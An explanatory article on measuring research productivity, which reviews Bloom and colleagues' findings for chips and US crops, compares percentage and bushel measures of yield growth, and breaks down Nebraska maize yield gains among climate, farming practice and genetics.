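# Crop Yields and Mortality as Tests of Research Productivity

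## How research productivity is calculated

Research productivity is the progress a field makes in a given period divided by the research effort that produced it. If ten plant breeders raise corn yields by 2% in a year, and forty years later the same 2% takes a hundred breeders, research productivity has fallen by a factor of ten. Economists care about this measure because, in growth theory, long-run gains in income per person come from new ideas. If research productivity keeps falling, a country has to keep increasing its research effort to maintain its growth rate.

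The best-known measurements of research productivity come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They circulated it as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in 2017 and published it in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. They applied one method to computer chips, four US crops, new drugs, deaths from cancer and heart disease, publicly traded firms and the US economy as a whole, and found that research productivity fell in almost every case.

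### The hypothesis

Many models of economic growth contain an idea production function, an equation that relates the rate of progress to research effort. Its simplest form, familiar from Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, is

growth rate of A = α × S

Here A is the level of technology. For a whole economy, economists usually measure A by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of all inputs combined; for a crop, A can be bushels per acre. S is the number of researchers, and α is the growth that each of them contributes. Dividing both sides by S gives the definition of research productivity:

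research productivity = growth rate of A ÷ S

Bloom and his co-authors test the hypothesis that research productivity, α, stays constant. If it does, a constant number of researchers can sustain constant exponential growth. A thousand researchers who produce 2% growth this year will produce 2% every year, and two thousand would produce 4%. A government that used subsidies to raise the number of researchers permanently would also raise the growth rate permanently. Much of growth theory depends on this assumption, so the test is of interest beyond agriculture and semiconductors.

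Data for the whole US economy fit poorly with the hypothesis that research productivity is constant. Bloom and colleagues calculate that since the 1930s, research effort has risen by a factor of 23 while TFP growth has drifted down, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Jones made much the same point in 1995, and defenders of the hypothesis replied that a larger economy makes more kinds of product. If the number of products grows as fast as the number of researchers, each product keeps a team of the same size and improves at the same rate. Research productivity could then stay constant for each product even if it fell sharply for the economy as a whole.

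Aggregate data cannot settle that debate about growth theory. The paper therefore examines narrow cases, such as one seed (corn) or one disease (breast cancer), where progress and research effort can be measured separately.

### From research budgets to researchers

Research statistics mostly measure spending, but S in the equation is a number of people. Bloom and colleagues therefore divide research spending by the wage of skilled workers and call the result the effective number of researchers. Skilled wages rise as technology improves, so a team of fixed size costs more every decade, and progress per dollar would fall even if each researcher achieved as much as before. Dividing by the wage removes this effect and gives the number of skilled people the budget could have hired, which is the quantity the hypothesis is about.

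Matt Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives a worked example. Suppose scientists earn $20,000 in 1950 and $80,000 in 2000, after inflation, and an industry's research budget grows from $20 million to $80 million. Dividing the budget by the salary gives 1,000 effective researchers in both years. The measure includes spending on equipment and materials, so if these take half the budget, the industry has 1,000 effective researchers but employs only 500 scientists.

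The method also partly adjusts for talent. If a growing field has to hire weaker researchers and pays them less, they add less to the total than they would in a simple headcount.

The choice of wage affects the result somewhat. The calculation uses the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. As more people went to college, the average graduate may have become less able. If so, the series understates how fast pay rose for a graduate of fixed ability, and the calculation overstates both the growth of research effort and the fall in research productivity. In the *Online Appendix* to the paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) added one percentage point a year to wage growth to see how much this could matter. The annual fall in research productivity for computer chips went from 6.8% to 5.8%. Using GDP per person instead of the wage gave 5.6%. Both figures are still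 far too large to fit the hypothesis.

### One idea, one proportional improvement

Ideas have no known natural unit, so Bloom and colleagues follow a convention common in growth theory and count one proportional improvement as one idea. An idea raises yields by, say, 1%, whatever their current level, rather than by a fixed number of bushels. Under this convention, a constant flow of ideas produces constant exponential growth, and the growth rate of A can serve as a measure of the number of new ideas.

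"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" acknowledges that much depends on this definition, which it calls convenient. It concedes that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is becoming harder to achieve.

People who agree on the data can still disagree about whether ideas got harder to find, depending on whether they measure yield growth in percentages or bushels. In a simplified example of Clancy's, US agricultural research stays roughly constant between 1980 and 2008 while corn yields rise by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year, from around 100 bushels to around 150. A gain of 1.5 bushels is 1.5% of the starting yield but only 1% of the final one, so research productivity falls by a third if growth is measured in percentages and stays the same if it is measured in bushels.

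Critics on two blogs, The Roots of Progress and Slate Star Codex, found it odd that the ratio compares a rate of growth with an absolute quantity of research. The number of transistors on a chip and the number of researchers have both grown exponentially, so they asked why the ratio doesn't use the same kind of measure for both. According to Slate Star Codex, several people raised this with Webb at a conference, and he answered that a discovery by its nature has a proportional effect. A new material that makes transistors 5% smaller along one dimension lets a manufacturer fit 5% more of them on a chip, whether the chip previously held a hundred or a million.

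Measuring progress as percentage growth is well justified for transistors. It is less clearly justified for crops, because a new gene might add about as many bushels to a poor variety as to a good one. It does not suit life expectancy, which has risen by a fairly steady number of years per decade rather than a steady percentage.

Scott Alexander, the blog's author, had a broader objection: the hypothesis that growth scales with the number of researchers was never plausible. If it had held since 1930, the US economy would now be growing by about 50% a year. He argued that people should always have expected steady progress from exponentially rising effort. If he is right, the measurements are still valid but less surprising. An economist could fairly reply that the standard models made this implausible assumption.

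Other units can reverse the result. A study of US firms' patents over 45 years, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026), found that the average number of patents per unit of research input had increased. The finding of Bloom and his co-authors is best read as one about exponential growth, as their alternative title suggests.

### Diminishing returns and the Moore's law benchmark

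If research productivity falls, α alone no longer describes it. A rival family of models, which Jones helped to found, adds a term for the level that technology has already reached:

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

Research productivity is now α × A^(−β), which shrinks as A rises. A higher exponent β (beta) means faster diminishing returns, and when β is zero the equation reduces to the original hypothesis.

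Reading β off the data takes one division. When A grows by 1%, the term A^(−β) falls by about β%. The yearly fall in research productivity is therefore β times the yearly growth of A, and so

β = yearly fall in research productivity ÷ yearly growth rate of A

Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is the clearest example. Doubling every two years means growth of about 35% a year, continuously compounded. Bloom and colleagues treat that rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. They measure research effort by adding up the research spending of some 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip equipment, then dividing by the wage of skilled workers. This measure, the number of effective researchers, rose by a factor of 18. Since growth was constant, research productivity fell by the same factor, or 6.8% a year. Dividing that rate of decline,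 rounded to 7%, by the 35% growth rate gives a β of 0.2.

Each doubling of transistor density cut research productivity by about 13%. That is a small drop, but density doubled more than twenty times in the period, and the drops compound to roughly the eighteenfold fall.

In the whole economy, TFP grew by only about 1.5% a year while research productivity fell by about 5%, so β is above 3 and one doubling of TFP would cut research productivity by around 90%. Research productivity fell faster per year in chips than in the economy, but chips have much milder diminishing returns. The yearly fall was steep because chips were improving rapidly, sustained by fast growth in research effort. Comparisons between fields should therefore keep the yearly fall in research productivity separate from β. Most of the crop estimates of β are much closer to the figure for the economy than to the one for chips.

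The estimate of 0.2 for β is uncertain mainly because it is debatable whose research should count. Semiconductor patents made up 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8% by 2010, so it is unclear how much of its later research budget went towards denser chips. With every firm's spending weighted by its share of semiconductor patents, research productivity falls by a factor of 8 instead of 18. With a broader count, it falls by a factor of 26. These correspond to β values of about 0.14 and 0.22, a narrow range by the standards of this literature. Missing data from the early years would be more worrying, because omitting research done in 1971 makes the later increase in research look too large. The data therefore include firms such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor; Intel accounted for just 0.4% of the 1971 total.

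β also depends on the series that stands for progress. Suppose engineers had recorded the number of transistors along one edge of a chip of fixed size, where Moore's law counts the number on its whole surface. The edge count grows half as fast. The research history would be identical, and β would come out at 0.4.

The equation also makes the simplifying assumption that doubling the number of researchers in a given year doubles the ideas they find, although some of them will duplicate each other's work. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, uses a more general equation that raises research effort to a power λ (lambda), which is below one when duplication is a problem. For chips, setting λ to one half would also halve the estimate of β, so the ratio λ/β, known as the returns parameter r, would stay at about 5. Bloom and colleagues keep λ at one in their main results, partly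 because economists have not agreed on a better value. They consider a λ of one half, which halves the growth of research effort, an extreme adjustment, and note that research productivity would still show a decline.

### Why crops and mortality, and why they are harder

Crops and diseases suit this kind of test because their outcomes are physical. A bushel of wheat or a death from heart disease means much the same in 2010 as in 1970, which is hard to claim for a patent or a firm's sales. The records are also long. The US Department of Agriculture has yields for each crop back to the 1960s, which can be matched with research spending from 1969 to 2009. The cancer series starts in 1975 and the heart disease series in 1968. Each case is also narrow enough to answer the objection about growing numbers of products.

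Research productivity is easier to calculate for chips than for crops or medicine, because increases in transistor density come almost entirely from engineers' work. Crop yields depend on the seed, but also on rain, pests, fertilizer and the farmer's decisions. Bad weather cuts yields by far more than good weather raises them, so the raw series is full of sudden drops and recoveries that have to be smoothed out. Deaths from heart disease fall when treatment improves, but also when fewer people develop the disease.

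These outside influences are confounders, meaning things other than research in the field that affect the output series. A confounder that adds the same amount to growth every year cannot by itself explain a large fall in research productivity; its contribution would have to change a lot over time. Suppose research effort rises fivefold while yields keep growing at 1.5% a year. For research productivity to have stayed constant, the part of that growth due to research must also have risen fivefold, for instance from 0.3 percentage points to the full 1.5. Weather and farming practice would then have contributed 1.2 points at the start and nothing by the end. That is a large change to assume, but a smaller shift of the same kind could still distort β considerably.

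The figures for research spending are also less certain than they look. No one publishes a yearly total for soybean research, whereas chip makers publish their research budgets. For private spending on seeds, the *Online Appendix* takes totals covering all crops and divides them using crop shares, which were available for only eight years between 1960 and 2001. It fills the gaps by linear interpolation. For private research on crop protection, such as pesticides, it has no direct data by crop, so it averages three related measures, one of which is the crops' shares of crop-protection sales.

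For diseases, Bloom and colleagues had no usable breakdown of spending, so they counted publications instead. Research effort on cancer is the number of articles in PubMed, the main index of medical literature, that carry the subject heading for tumours. A stricter measure includes only those that concern clinical trials. Output is measured in years of life saved rather than as a growth rate. The size of β would therefore depend on the units, and Bloom and colleagues report no β for any disease. The medical cases can show whether research productivity fell and how fast, but they provide no β to compare with the 0.2 for chips.

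## Corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat: yield growth against seed research

Research productivity in US corn breeding fell by a factor of 52 between 1969 and 2009, according to the 2017 working paper by Bloom and colleagues. They ran the same calculation for soybeans, cotton and wheat, using both a narrow and a broad count of research for each of the four crops. Seven of the eight results show declines, by factors ranging from about 4 to 52, and one of the two cotton results shows a rise.

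### From harvests to yield growth

The output series are the national average yields that the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) publishes, in bushels per acre for corn, soybeans and wheat and in pounds per acre for cotton. They measure farmers' harvests, not breeders' results on trial plots. Bloom and colleagues divide the harvest by the acres planted, so a field lost to drought lowers the average.

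To smooth out the effects of weather, they use the Hodrick–Prescott filter, a standard tool in economics for separating a trend from the fluctuations around it. It finds the line that stays close to the data while bending as little as possible. If y is the yield in each year and τ (tau) is the trend, the filter chooses the values of τ that minimize

sum of (y − τ)² + 400 × sum of (change in the slope of τ)²

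The first term penalizes distance from the data, and the second penalizes bends in the trend. The smoothing parameter, 400, sets the weight on the second term. If it were zero, the trend would reproduce the data, and if it were extremely large, the trend would be a straight line.

Idea output in a given year is the average annual growth of the smoothed yield over the following five years, so the figure for 1969 is the average annual growth from 1969 to 1974. For the four crops together, yield growth has averaged around 1.5% a year since 1960, and yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015.

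Looking five years ahead gives new seed some time to reach farmers' fields, but research can take much longer than that to affect yields, a problem Alston and Pardey (2022) discuss in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* The calculation also credits research with all of the trend growth in yields, including any part that came from better farming practice or a more favorable climate.

### Two counts of research

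Agricultural statistics sort crop research into five kinds: biological efficiency, protection and maintenance, mechanization, management, and post-harvest work. Bloom and colleagues leave out the last three.

The narrow count includes only research on biological efficiency, which means cross-breeding and genetic modification. Some of this work raises yields directly, and some raises them indirectly by making plants resistant to insects, tolerant of herbicides or better at taking up nutrients. The broad count adds research on protection and maintenance, such as developing pesticides and herbicides.

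Both counts convert public and private spending in the United States into effective researchers. For private research, Bloom and colleagues start from a USDA series and divide it among crops using shares from five publications published between 1983 and 2016. For public research, they take the spending on each crop from a USDA database and use a book by the agricultural economists Wallace Huffman and Robert Evenson to divide it between breeding, protection and other purposes. Errors in these shares matter more for a single crop than for the four together, since research wrongly assigned to corn is missing from another crop.

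The narrow count grew much faster than the broad one. For corn, the narrow count rose 23-fold and the broad count 5.3-fold, so seed research's share of the broad count must have grown 4.3-fold. Since that share can't exceed 100%, it was at most 23% in 1969. The same reasoning gives upper limits of 31% for soybeans, 16% for cotton and 33% for wheat. So at least two-thirds of the research in each crop's broad count in 1969 was on protection and maintenance.

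This is a good reason to prefer the broad count. The yield series is the same for both counts, so any growth that new pesticides brought in the 1970s is included in output either way. The narrow count credits that growth to a small group of breeders, so their productivity looks extraordinarily high in 1969 and its later fall looks steeper than it was. The narrow count also changes when companies switch methods. If a company stops developing an insecticide and instead breeds insect resistance into the plant, the narrow count rises, even though the company has only redirected its research.

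The broad count also has a weakness, because it includes maintenance research, which keeps yields from falling as pests and diseases adapt. A scientist who prevents a 2% loss has done something valuable but has added nothing to yield growth. If maintenance takes up a growing share of the work, measured research productivity will fall even if the scientists are as effective as ever.

### Results for 1969–2009

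The table gives the results from the working paper. The narrow count covers seed research only, and the broad count adds crop protection.

| Crop and count | Rise in research effort | Effort, per year | Fall in research productivity | Productivity, per year | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn, narrow | 23.0-fold | +7.8% | 52.2-fold | −9.9% | 7.2 |
| Corn, broad | 5.3-fold | +4.2% | 12.0-fold | −6.2% | 4.5 |
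| Soybeans, narrow | 23.4-fold | +7.9% | 18.7-fold | −7.3% | 6.3 |
| Soybeans, broad | 7.3-fold | +5.0% | 5.8-fold | −4.4% | 3.8 |
| Cotton, narrow | 10.6-fold | +5.9% | 3.8-fold | −3.4% | 2.5 |
| Cotton, broad | 1.7-fold | +1.3% | 0.6-fold (a rise) | +1.3% | −0.9 |
| Wheat, narrow | 6.1-fold | +4.5% | 11.7-fold | −6.1% | 6.8 |
| Wheat, broad | 2.0-fold | +1.7% | 3.8-fold | −3.3% | 3.7 |

At these rates, research productivity in corn halves every 7 years on the narrow count and every 11 years on the broad one. For wheat, the half-lives are 11 and 21 years.

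In their text, Bloom and colleagues put the average decline at about 6% a year with the narrow count and about 4% with the broad one. Simple averages of the rows are 6.7% and 3.2%, so the choice of count makes somewhat more difference than in their summary.

Allowing for duplicated work changes the results less. In an appendix, they raise research effort to the power of 0.75, which reduces its growth rate by a quarter. On the narrow count, research productivity then falls by 7.9% a year for corn, 5.4% for soybeans, 5.0% for wheat and 1.9% for cotton. On the broad count, it falls by 5.2% a year for corn, 3.2% for soybeans and 2.9% for wheat, while for cotton it rises by 1.6% a year, slightly faster than without the adjustment.

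### More effort or slower growth?

Research productivity can fall because yields grow more slowly or because the same growth takes more researchers. The two parts multiply:

fall in research productivity = rise in effort × (yield growth at the start ÷ yield growth at the end)

Research productivity for corn fell by a factor of 52.2, the product of a 23.0-fold rise in research effort and a slowdown in yield growth by a factor of about 2.3. Most of the fall therefore comes from the extra effort. For wheat, research productivity fell by a factor of 11.7, as effort rose 6.1-fold and yield growth slowed by a factor of about 1.9.

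In soybeans, yield growth was about a quarter higher at the end than at the start, so research productivity fell by less than effort rose. Cotton's yield growth increased more, to 2.8 times its starting rate. As a result, research productivity fell only by a factor of 3.8 on the narrow count, although effort rose 10.6-fold. On the broad count, effort rose 1.7-fold, less than yield growth did, so research productivity rose.

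The choice of research count changes how much of the fall in research productivity comes from slower yield growth, although yield growth itself is the same under either count. With the broad count for wheat, research effort doubled and yield growth roughly halved, so each accounts for about half of the fall.

The growth part is also the less reliable of the two, because it depends on two five-year windows. The second window, 2009 to 2014, includes the severe drought of 2012 and falls at the end of the yield series, where there are few later years to correct the smoothed trend. Smoothing reduces the influence of a single bad harvest but doesn't remove it. A fivefold or twentyfold rise in research effort is much harder to attribute to weather.

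Cotton's apparent rise in research productivity depends on the two periods compared. If yields had grown at the same rate in both, the broad count would show a 1.7-fold fall instead. The rise therefore doesn't show that ideas became easier to find in cotton research.

Corn and soybeans are the better test of the hypothesis that research productivity is constant. If it were, a 23-fold rise in research effort would have raised yield growth from 1% a year to 23%. Even the broad counts of research effort imply growth of more than 5%. Yield growth did not rise this much. Cotton and wheat are a weaker test because, as Clancy points out, research on these crops stayed roughly constant for long periods. When effort hardly changes, the hypothesis predicts little change in growth, so the data must be much more accurate to show that it is wrong.

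### What the β values mean

On the narrow count, research productivity for corn fell 9.9% a year while yields grew about 1.4% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a β of 7.2, which means each 1% gain in yields went with a fall of about 7% in research productivity. The corresponding fall for chips was 0.2%.

A doubling of yields would reduce research productivity by a factor of 2^β. For corn, this factor is about 23 with the broad count and nearly 150 with the narrow count. These are extrapolations, since corn yields did not quite double in the period.

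β can also be restated as a return on research. In the growth equation with diminishing returns, the growth rate of A is α × A^(−β) × S. Multiplying both sides by A^β and adding up over time shows that A^β grows in proportion to cumulative research effort. Doubling that cumulative effort therefore multiplies A by 2^(1/β). For corn, this means a 10% higher yield on the narrow count and a 17% higher yield on the broad one. For chips, with a β of 0.2, it means a 32-fold increase in the number of transistors. The returns parameter r, which is 1/β when researchers don't duplicate each other's work, is 0.14 or 0.22 for corn and 5 for chips.

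A high β does not always mean a large fall in research productivity. On the narrow count, wheat's β is 6.8 and corn's is 7.2, although research productivity fell by a factor of 12 for wheat and 52 for corn. Calculating β involves dividing by yield growth, which was only about 0.9% a year for wheat. Dividing by such a small number makes β large and magnifies errors. If the true growth due to research averaged 0.6% a year, with the same proportional slowdown, wheat's β would be above 10.

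The model provides a second way to estimate β, which avoids the two five-year windows. Bloom and colleagues show that if yields grow at a constant rate, that rate must equal the growth rate of effort divided by β. Turning this around, β is the growth of effort divided by the average growth of yields. Applied to the figures in their table, this gives the following values:

| Crop | β from the table, narrow | β from average growth, narrow | β from the table, broad | β from average growth, broad |
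|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 7.2 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| Soybeans | 6.3 | 6.8 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Cotton | 2.5 | 4.3 | −0.9 | just under 1 |
| Wheat | 6.8 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

With the second method, the estimates for soybeans barely change, cotton's estimate is no longer negative, and the broad estimate for wheat falls by half. This method assumes steady yield growth, so it ignores any true slowdown in corn and wheat. Still, the difference between the columns roughly shows how uncertain β is for a single crop. For corn, it is better to report a range of 3 to 7 than a single value of 7.2.

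### Percentages or bushels

All of these figures measure progress in percentages. If yields rise by a fixed number of bushels each year, the growth rate is that gain divided by the current yield, so it halves when the yield doubles.

Grassini, Eskridge and Cassman (2013), in *Distinguishing between yield advances and yield plateaus in historical crop production trends*, found that rice yields in India, for example, rose by a steady 45 kilograms per hectare each year. In 1970, when the average yield was about 1,500 kilograms, that gain was an increase of 2.9%. By 2010, the yield had reached about 3,300 kilograms, and the same gain was an increase of only 1.3%.

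A straight line fitted to official US corn yields from 1965 to 2011 rises by 114 kilograms per hectare a year, or 1.8 bushels per acre. It reaches about 157 bushels per acre in 2010, which implies about 83 bushels in 1969 and 156 in 2009. Because the yearly gain is constant while yields rise, annual percentage growth falls from 2.2% to 1.2% between those two years, a factor of 1.9.

Narrow research effort on corn rose 23-fold. If yields grew by the same 1.8 bushels each year, research productivity fell 23-fold measured in bushels and about 43-fold (23 × 1.9) measured in percentages. On the broad count of research effort, it fell 5.3-fold in bushels and about 10-fold in percentages.

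Changing the unit therefore alters the result by a factor of about two, while changing the research count alters it by a factor of more than four. Using bushels removes about half of the measured fall for corn, but a large fall remains.

The 43-fold fall is smaller than the 52-fold fall in the working paper because the straight line smooths out everything except the long-run trend. In the paper's filtered series, corn growth slowed by a factor of 2.3 instead of 1.9, so the gain in bushels was also somewhat smaller after 2009 than after 1969. Grassini and colleagues allowed the line to bend at one, two or three points and found no change in the yearly gain, so the difference is probably due more to the two windows than to a lasting slowdown.

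The same conversion works for the other crops. Whatever path yields take, the fall in percentage terms equals the fall in bushels (or pounds) times the factor by which yields rose. The average growth rates behind the β values imply that, over the forty years, yields rose about 1.7-fold for corn and cotton, 1.6-fold for soybeans and 1.4-fold for wheat. Dividing by these factors gives:

| Crop | Narrow, in percentages | Narrow, in bushels or pounds | Broad, in percentages | Broad, in bushels or pounds |
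|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 52-fold fall | 30-fold fall | 12-fold fall | 7-fold fall |
| Soybeans | 19-fold fall | 12-fold fall | 5.8-fold fall | 3.7-fold fall |
| Cotton | 3.8-fold fall | 2.2-fold fall | 1.7-fold rise | 2.9-fold rise |
| Wheat | 12-fold fall | 8-fold fall | 3.8-fold fall | 2.7-fold fall |

Measuring yield gains in bushels instead of growth rates does not change the direction of any result. Multiplying the growth equation by A turns the growth rate on the left into a gain in bushels and changes the exponent on the right from −β to 1 − β, which subtracts exactly one from β. Corn's β falls from 7.2 to 6.2, which still implies a steep decline in research productivity.

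A steady gain in bushels per researcher therefore means β is one, and a steady percentage gain means β is zero. The choice of unit can reverse a result only when β is between zero and one. For chips, β is 0.2, and percentage growth per researcher fell 18-fold while the number of transistors each researcher added to a chip rose enormously. The same can happen with AI measures that grow by large factors.

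The length of the period matters for the same reason. Boussios's *A Slowdown in U.S. Crop Yield Growth* reports that US corn yields have risen from 38.2 to 152.6 bushels per harvested acre since the middle of the twentieth century. If yields had grown by the same number of bushels each year during that fourfold increase, percentage growth would have fallen by a factor of four, so the choice between bushels and percentages would matter twice as much as it does from 1969 to 2009.

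### Which shape fits the yields

If yields do follow a straight line, bushels are arguably the natural unit for measuring their growth. Grassini and colleagues tested this pattern for rice, wheat and maize (corn) in 36 combinations of crop and region, using data from 1965 to 2010 or 2011. They fitted six shapes to each combination: a straight line, an exponential, a line that bends once, a line followed by a plateau, a plateau followed by a line, and a curve that levels off. They chose among the shapes by how closely each fitted, how few parameters it needed and whether its errors showed a pattern over time.

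Straight lines, with or without a bend or plateau, fit all 36 cases adequately. In 10 of them, a single line was enough for the whole period. Exponential curves fit poorly, with errors that drifted over time in 75% of cases. Percentage growth did not stay constant or rise consistently in any case.

US corn is one of the few cases where the exponential did well, fitting slightly better than the straight line, though the difference in typical error was 2% or less. Grassini and colleagues still chose the line because the gain in bushels had been steady, exponentials had a poor record elsewhere, and they considered the exponential forecast implausible. It would require average gains from 2010 to 2030 to be 50 to 70% larger than past gains.

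These are reasonable grounds, but they come mostly from outside the US corn data, which can't show whether growth was linear or exponential. A straight line and an exponential that both start at 83 bushels in 1969 and end at 156 in 2009 are never more than about 6 bushels apart, and a single drought can lower the national average by several times that much. An exponential also fit US wheat yields about as well as a straight line.

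Over the longer run, corn yields look like a series of straight lines. *Historical Corn Grain Yields For The U.S* (2017) identifies only two major shifts in the trend since USDA records began in 1866, with steady increases since the late 1930s. Neither a single exponential nor a single straight line for the whole period would fit the decades before the 1930s.

Plateaus are a more serious problem for both units. Grassini and colleagues found them in 14 of the 36 cases, including wheat in the United Kingdom, France and Germany and rice in China, Japan and South Korea. In these cases, yields rose for decades, then stopped rising and did not resume their earlier growth. The most likely explanation is that farmers were approaching a biological ceiling, the yield a crop would reach if limited only by sunlight, temperature, carbon dioxide and, without irrigation, rainfall. Weather cycles, poorer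 soils and policy may also have contributed.

When yields plateau, growth is zero in both bushels and percentages, so changing the unit doesn't help. A constant β also describes a plateau poorly. Under the growth equation, adding researchers can always raise yields, though each further gain takes more of them. Near a biological ceiling, the number needed would rise without limit. Forecasts that use a β estimated from a period of steady growth may therefore be too optimistic.

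US corn yields as a whole had not plateaued by 2011. The one possible warning came from irrigated corn in the western Corn Belt, where the yield trend over the last ten years of data was statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, ten years is a short period, and the full series showed no plateau.

Grassini and colleagues also compared yields with research, but used total agricultural research instead of research on a single crop. US public and private spending on it rose by 58% from 1981 to 2000, while corn yields kept gaining the same number of bushels a year. They concluded that the gain per unit of research had decreased substantially. By their measure, research grew by about 2.4% a year, compared with 4.2% for the broad count of corn research and 7.8% for the narrow one. The fall in research productivity is therefore smaller, but it appears even when gains are measured in bushels,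 the unit most favorable to research.

### Should percentage growth be the benchmark?

Linear growth in yields does not settle what economists should have expected from research. Clancy's OECD review treats the choice of metric as central to the dispute over the findings. One of its examples of constant proportional progress is US corn yields doubling every 20 years. On the linear trend, yields take 46 years to double from their 1969 level and another 91 years to double again, so steady gains in bushels are a severe slowdown by that standard.

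Bloom and colleagues use proportional growth because the models they are testing use it. They add that patent statistics for most of the twentieth century are consistent with treating ideas as proportional improvements. They also say this definition makes the measure economically relevant, because growth theory tries to explain exponential growth in living standards.

This is a sound reason for testing the models in percentages, but it doesn't show that plant breeding works that way. The blog Nintil makes the related point that some technologies improve exponentially, some faster and others only linearly. Its author accepts that research productivity fell in the chip industry but suggests that the models, not the researchers, may be at fault.

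Some economists now doubt that even the whole economy grows exponentially. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) argues that TFP rises by a roughly constant amount, and that this amount changed in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. If so, living standards would keep improving by ever larger amounts while the growth rate drifted toward zero. A commenter in the forum thread *Discussion on Thomas Philippon’s paper on TFP growth being linear* points to a reanalysis in which exponential models perform better over long periods when the two models are compared fairly. According to that reanalysis, the better linear fit in recent data comes more from assumptions about random errors than from growth itself.

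Philippon has since returned to the question in *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026; this is Callum Jones, not the Charles Jones who worked with Bloom). The paper finds that a Bayesian comparison favors the additive model even when that model is given a low prior probability, and that professional forecasts fit the additive model and not the exponential one. These findings strengthen the case for constant increments in recent decades but leave the dispute about earlier centuries open.

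Research effort across the economy has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, so research productivity would have fallen even if TFP growth had been additive. With the same TFP gain each year, the gain per researcher would have fallen 23-fold, compared with the 41-fold fall that Bloom and colleagues found by measuring growth in percentages.

The better unit depends on the purpose. Anyone planning a food supply needs to measure growth in bushels, and assuming percentage growth can lead to serious errors. Grassini and colleagues cite a projection that irrigated rice yields in California would grow by 1.4% a year from 2010 to 2050, reaching about 15,000 kilograms per hectare. The actual yield was about 9,000 kilograms and had not increased since 1990. Neither unit may suit someone measuring the value of farm technology, because a seed that saves labor or chemicals can be an improvement without raising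 yields. Clancy recommends TFP for this purpose in *Is Technological Progress Slowing?*.

For corn and soybeans, every estimate of β is above 3, so measuring yield growth in bushels rather than percentages makes little difference to whether research productivity looks constant. The estimates for wheat, between 1.9 and 6.8, also exceed one. The exception is cotton, whose β is just under one with the broad count and average growth rates. That is close to what a constant gain in pounds per researcher would produce.

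## Nebraska maize: separating seeds from weather and farming practice

Weather and changes in farming practice account for part of the growth in corn yields that Bloom and colleagues credit to seed research. In *Climate and agronomy, not genetics, underpin recent maize yield gains*, Rizzo, Monzon and colleagues (2022) attributed 48% of the yield gain in Nebraska's irrigated maize (corn) between 2005 and 2018 to a favorable climate trend, 39% to farming practice and 13% to better genetics. Plant breeders, using a different method, estimate a much larger genetic share.

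### Dividing the yield gain

Three of Nebraska's Natural Resources Districts, local authorities for soil and water, require farmers to report the yield and inputs of each field. Rizzo and colleagues used records from about 3,000 fields a year, 41,147 in all. Farmers irrigate these fields, so drought matters little, and temperature and sunlight are the main weather influences. Yields averaged 13.2 tonnes per hectare (about 210 bushels per acre) and rose by about 186 kilograms per hectare (3 bushels per acre) each year.

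To find the contribution of climate, the team used Hybrid-Maize, a crop model that simulates the plant's growth day by day. They ran it with each year's actual weather but kept the seed and farming practices fixed. The model calculates yield potential, the maximum yield of a well-watered crop without pests or disease. Since only the weather and the carbon dioxide level changed from year to year, any trend in the simulated yields had to come from them.

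Simulated yields rose by 89 kilograms a year. Grain had more time to fill, mainly because temperatures were cooler, so the plants collected more sunlight in total even though the days did not get brighter. Rising carbon dioxide accounted for only 6 of the 89 kilograms.

To estimate the effect of changes in farming practice, Rizzo and colleagues surveyed 268 farmers about what they did around 2005 and 2018, and took fertilizer rates from the district records. They multiplied each change by the yield response that earlier research had found for it, then divided by 14 to get a yearly effect.

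| Practice | Around 2005 | Around 2018 | Yield gain per year (kg per hectare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen fertilizer, kg per hectare | 187 | 220 | +50 |
| Seeds planted per square meter | 7.4 | 8.0 | +28 |
| Fields sprayed with fungicide or insecticide | 27% | 61% | +7 |
| Fields rotated with soybeans | 48% | 54% | +2 |
| Fields under conservation tillage | 33% | 83% | −13 |

Apart from rounding, these add up to 73 kilograms a year. The team had no direct measurement of genetic improvement, so they took what was left:

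186 (total) − 89 (climate) − 73 (farming practice) = 24 (genetics)

### What a remainder can show

The genetic share is found by subtraction, so any errors in the estimates for climate and farming practice carry over into it. If those two estimates were both 10% too high, a combined 16 kilograms, the genetic gain would be 40 kilograms instead of 24, or about 22% of the total. If both were 10% too low, the genetic gain would be 8 kilograms, or about 4%.

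The step from simulated to real fields may introduce error. Rizzo and colleagues subtracted the whole rise in yield potential from the rise in farm yields, but farms reached only 84% of their yield potential. If farms also captured only 84% of the benefit of better weather, climate added 75 kilograms and genetics added 38, which is 20% of the total.

The remainder also includes the effects of anything that wasn't measured. The model omits changes in ozone, for example, which damages crops. Seeds with built-in resistance to insects or herbicides raise farm yields without raising yield potential, and their effect is counted in the genetic share too. Rizzo and colleagues accept that errors can accumulate in this share but see no reason to expect a consistent bias in either direction.

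Even so, the calculation somewhat limits how much of the gain genetics could plausibly explain. If better seed accounted for half of the gain, climate and farming practice together would have contributed 93 kilograms a year, not the estimated 162. An error of that size is possible, but imprecise measurement of one or two practices would not be enough to cause it.

The result also applies only to fields with plenty of water and yields already close to their potential, over 14 years. Breeding that helps maize survive a drought would hardly show up in such fields.

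### Old and new hybrids side by side

Breeders usually measure genetic progress with side-by-side trials. They take hybrids (seed from crosses between inbred lines) released in different decades, grow them in the same fields and seasons, and plot yield against year of release. All the hybrids get the same weather and fertilizer, so the slope should be the yearly gain from breeding.

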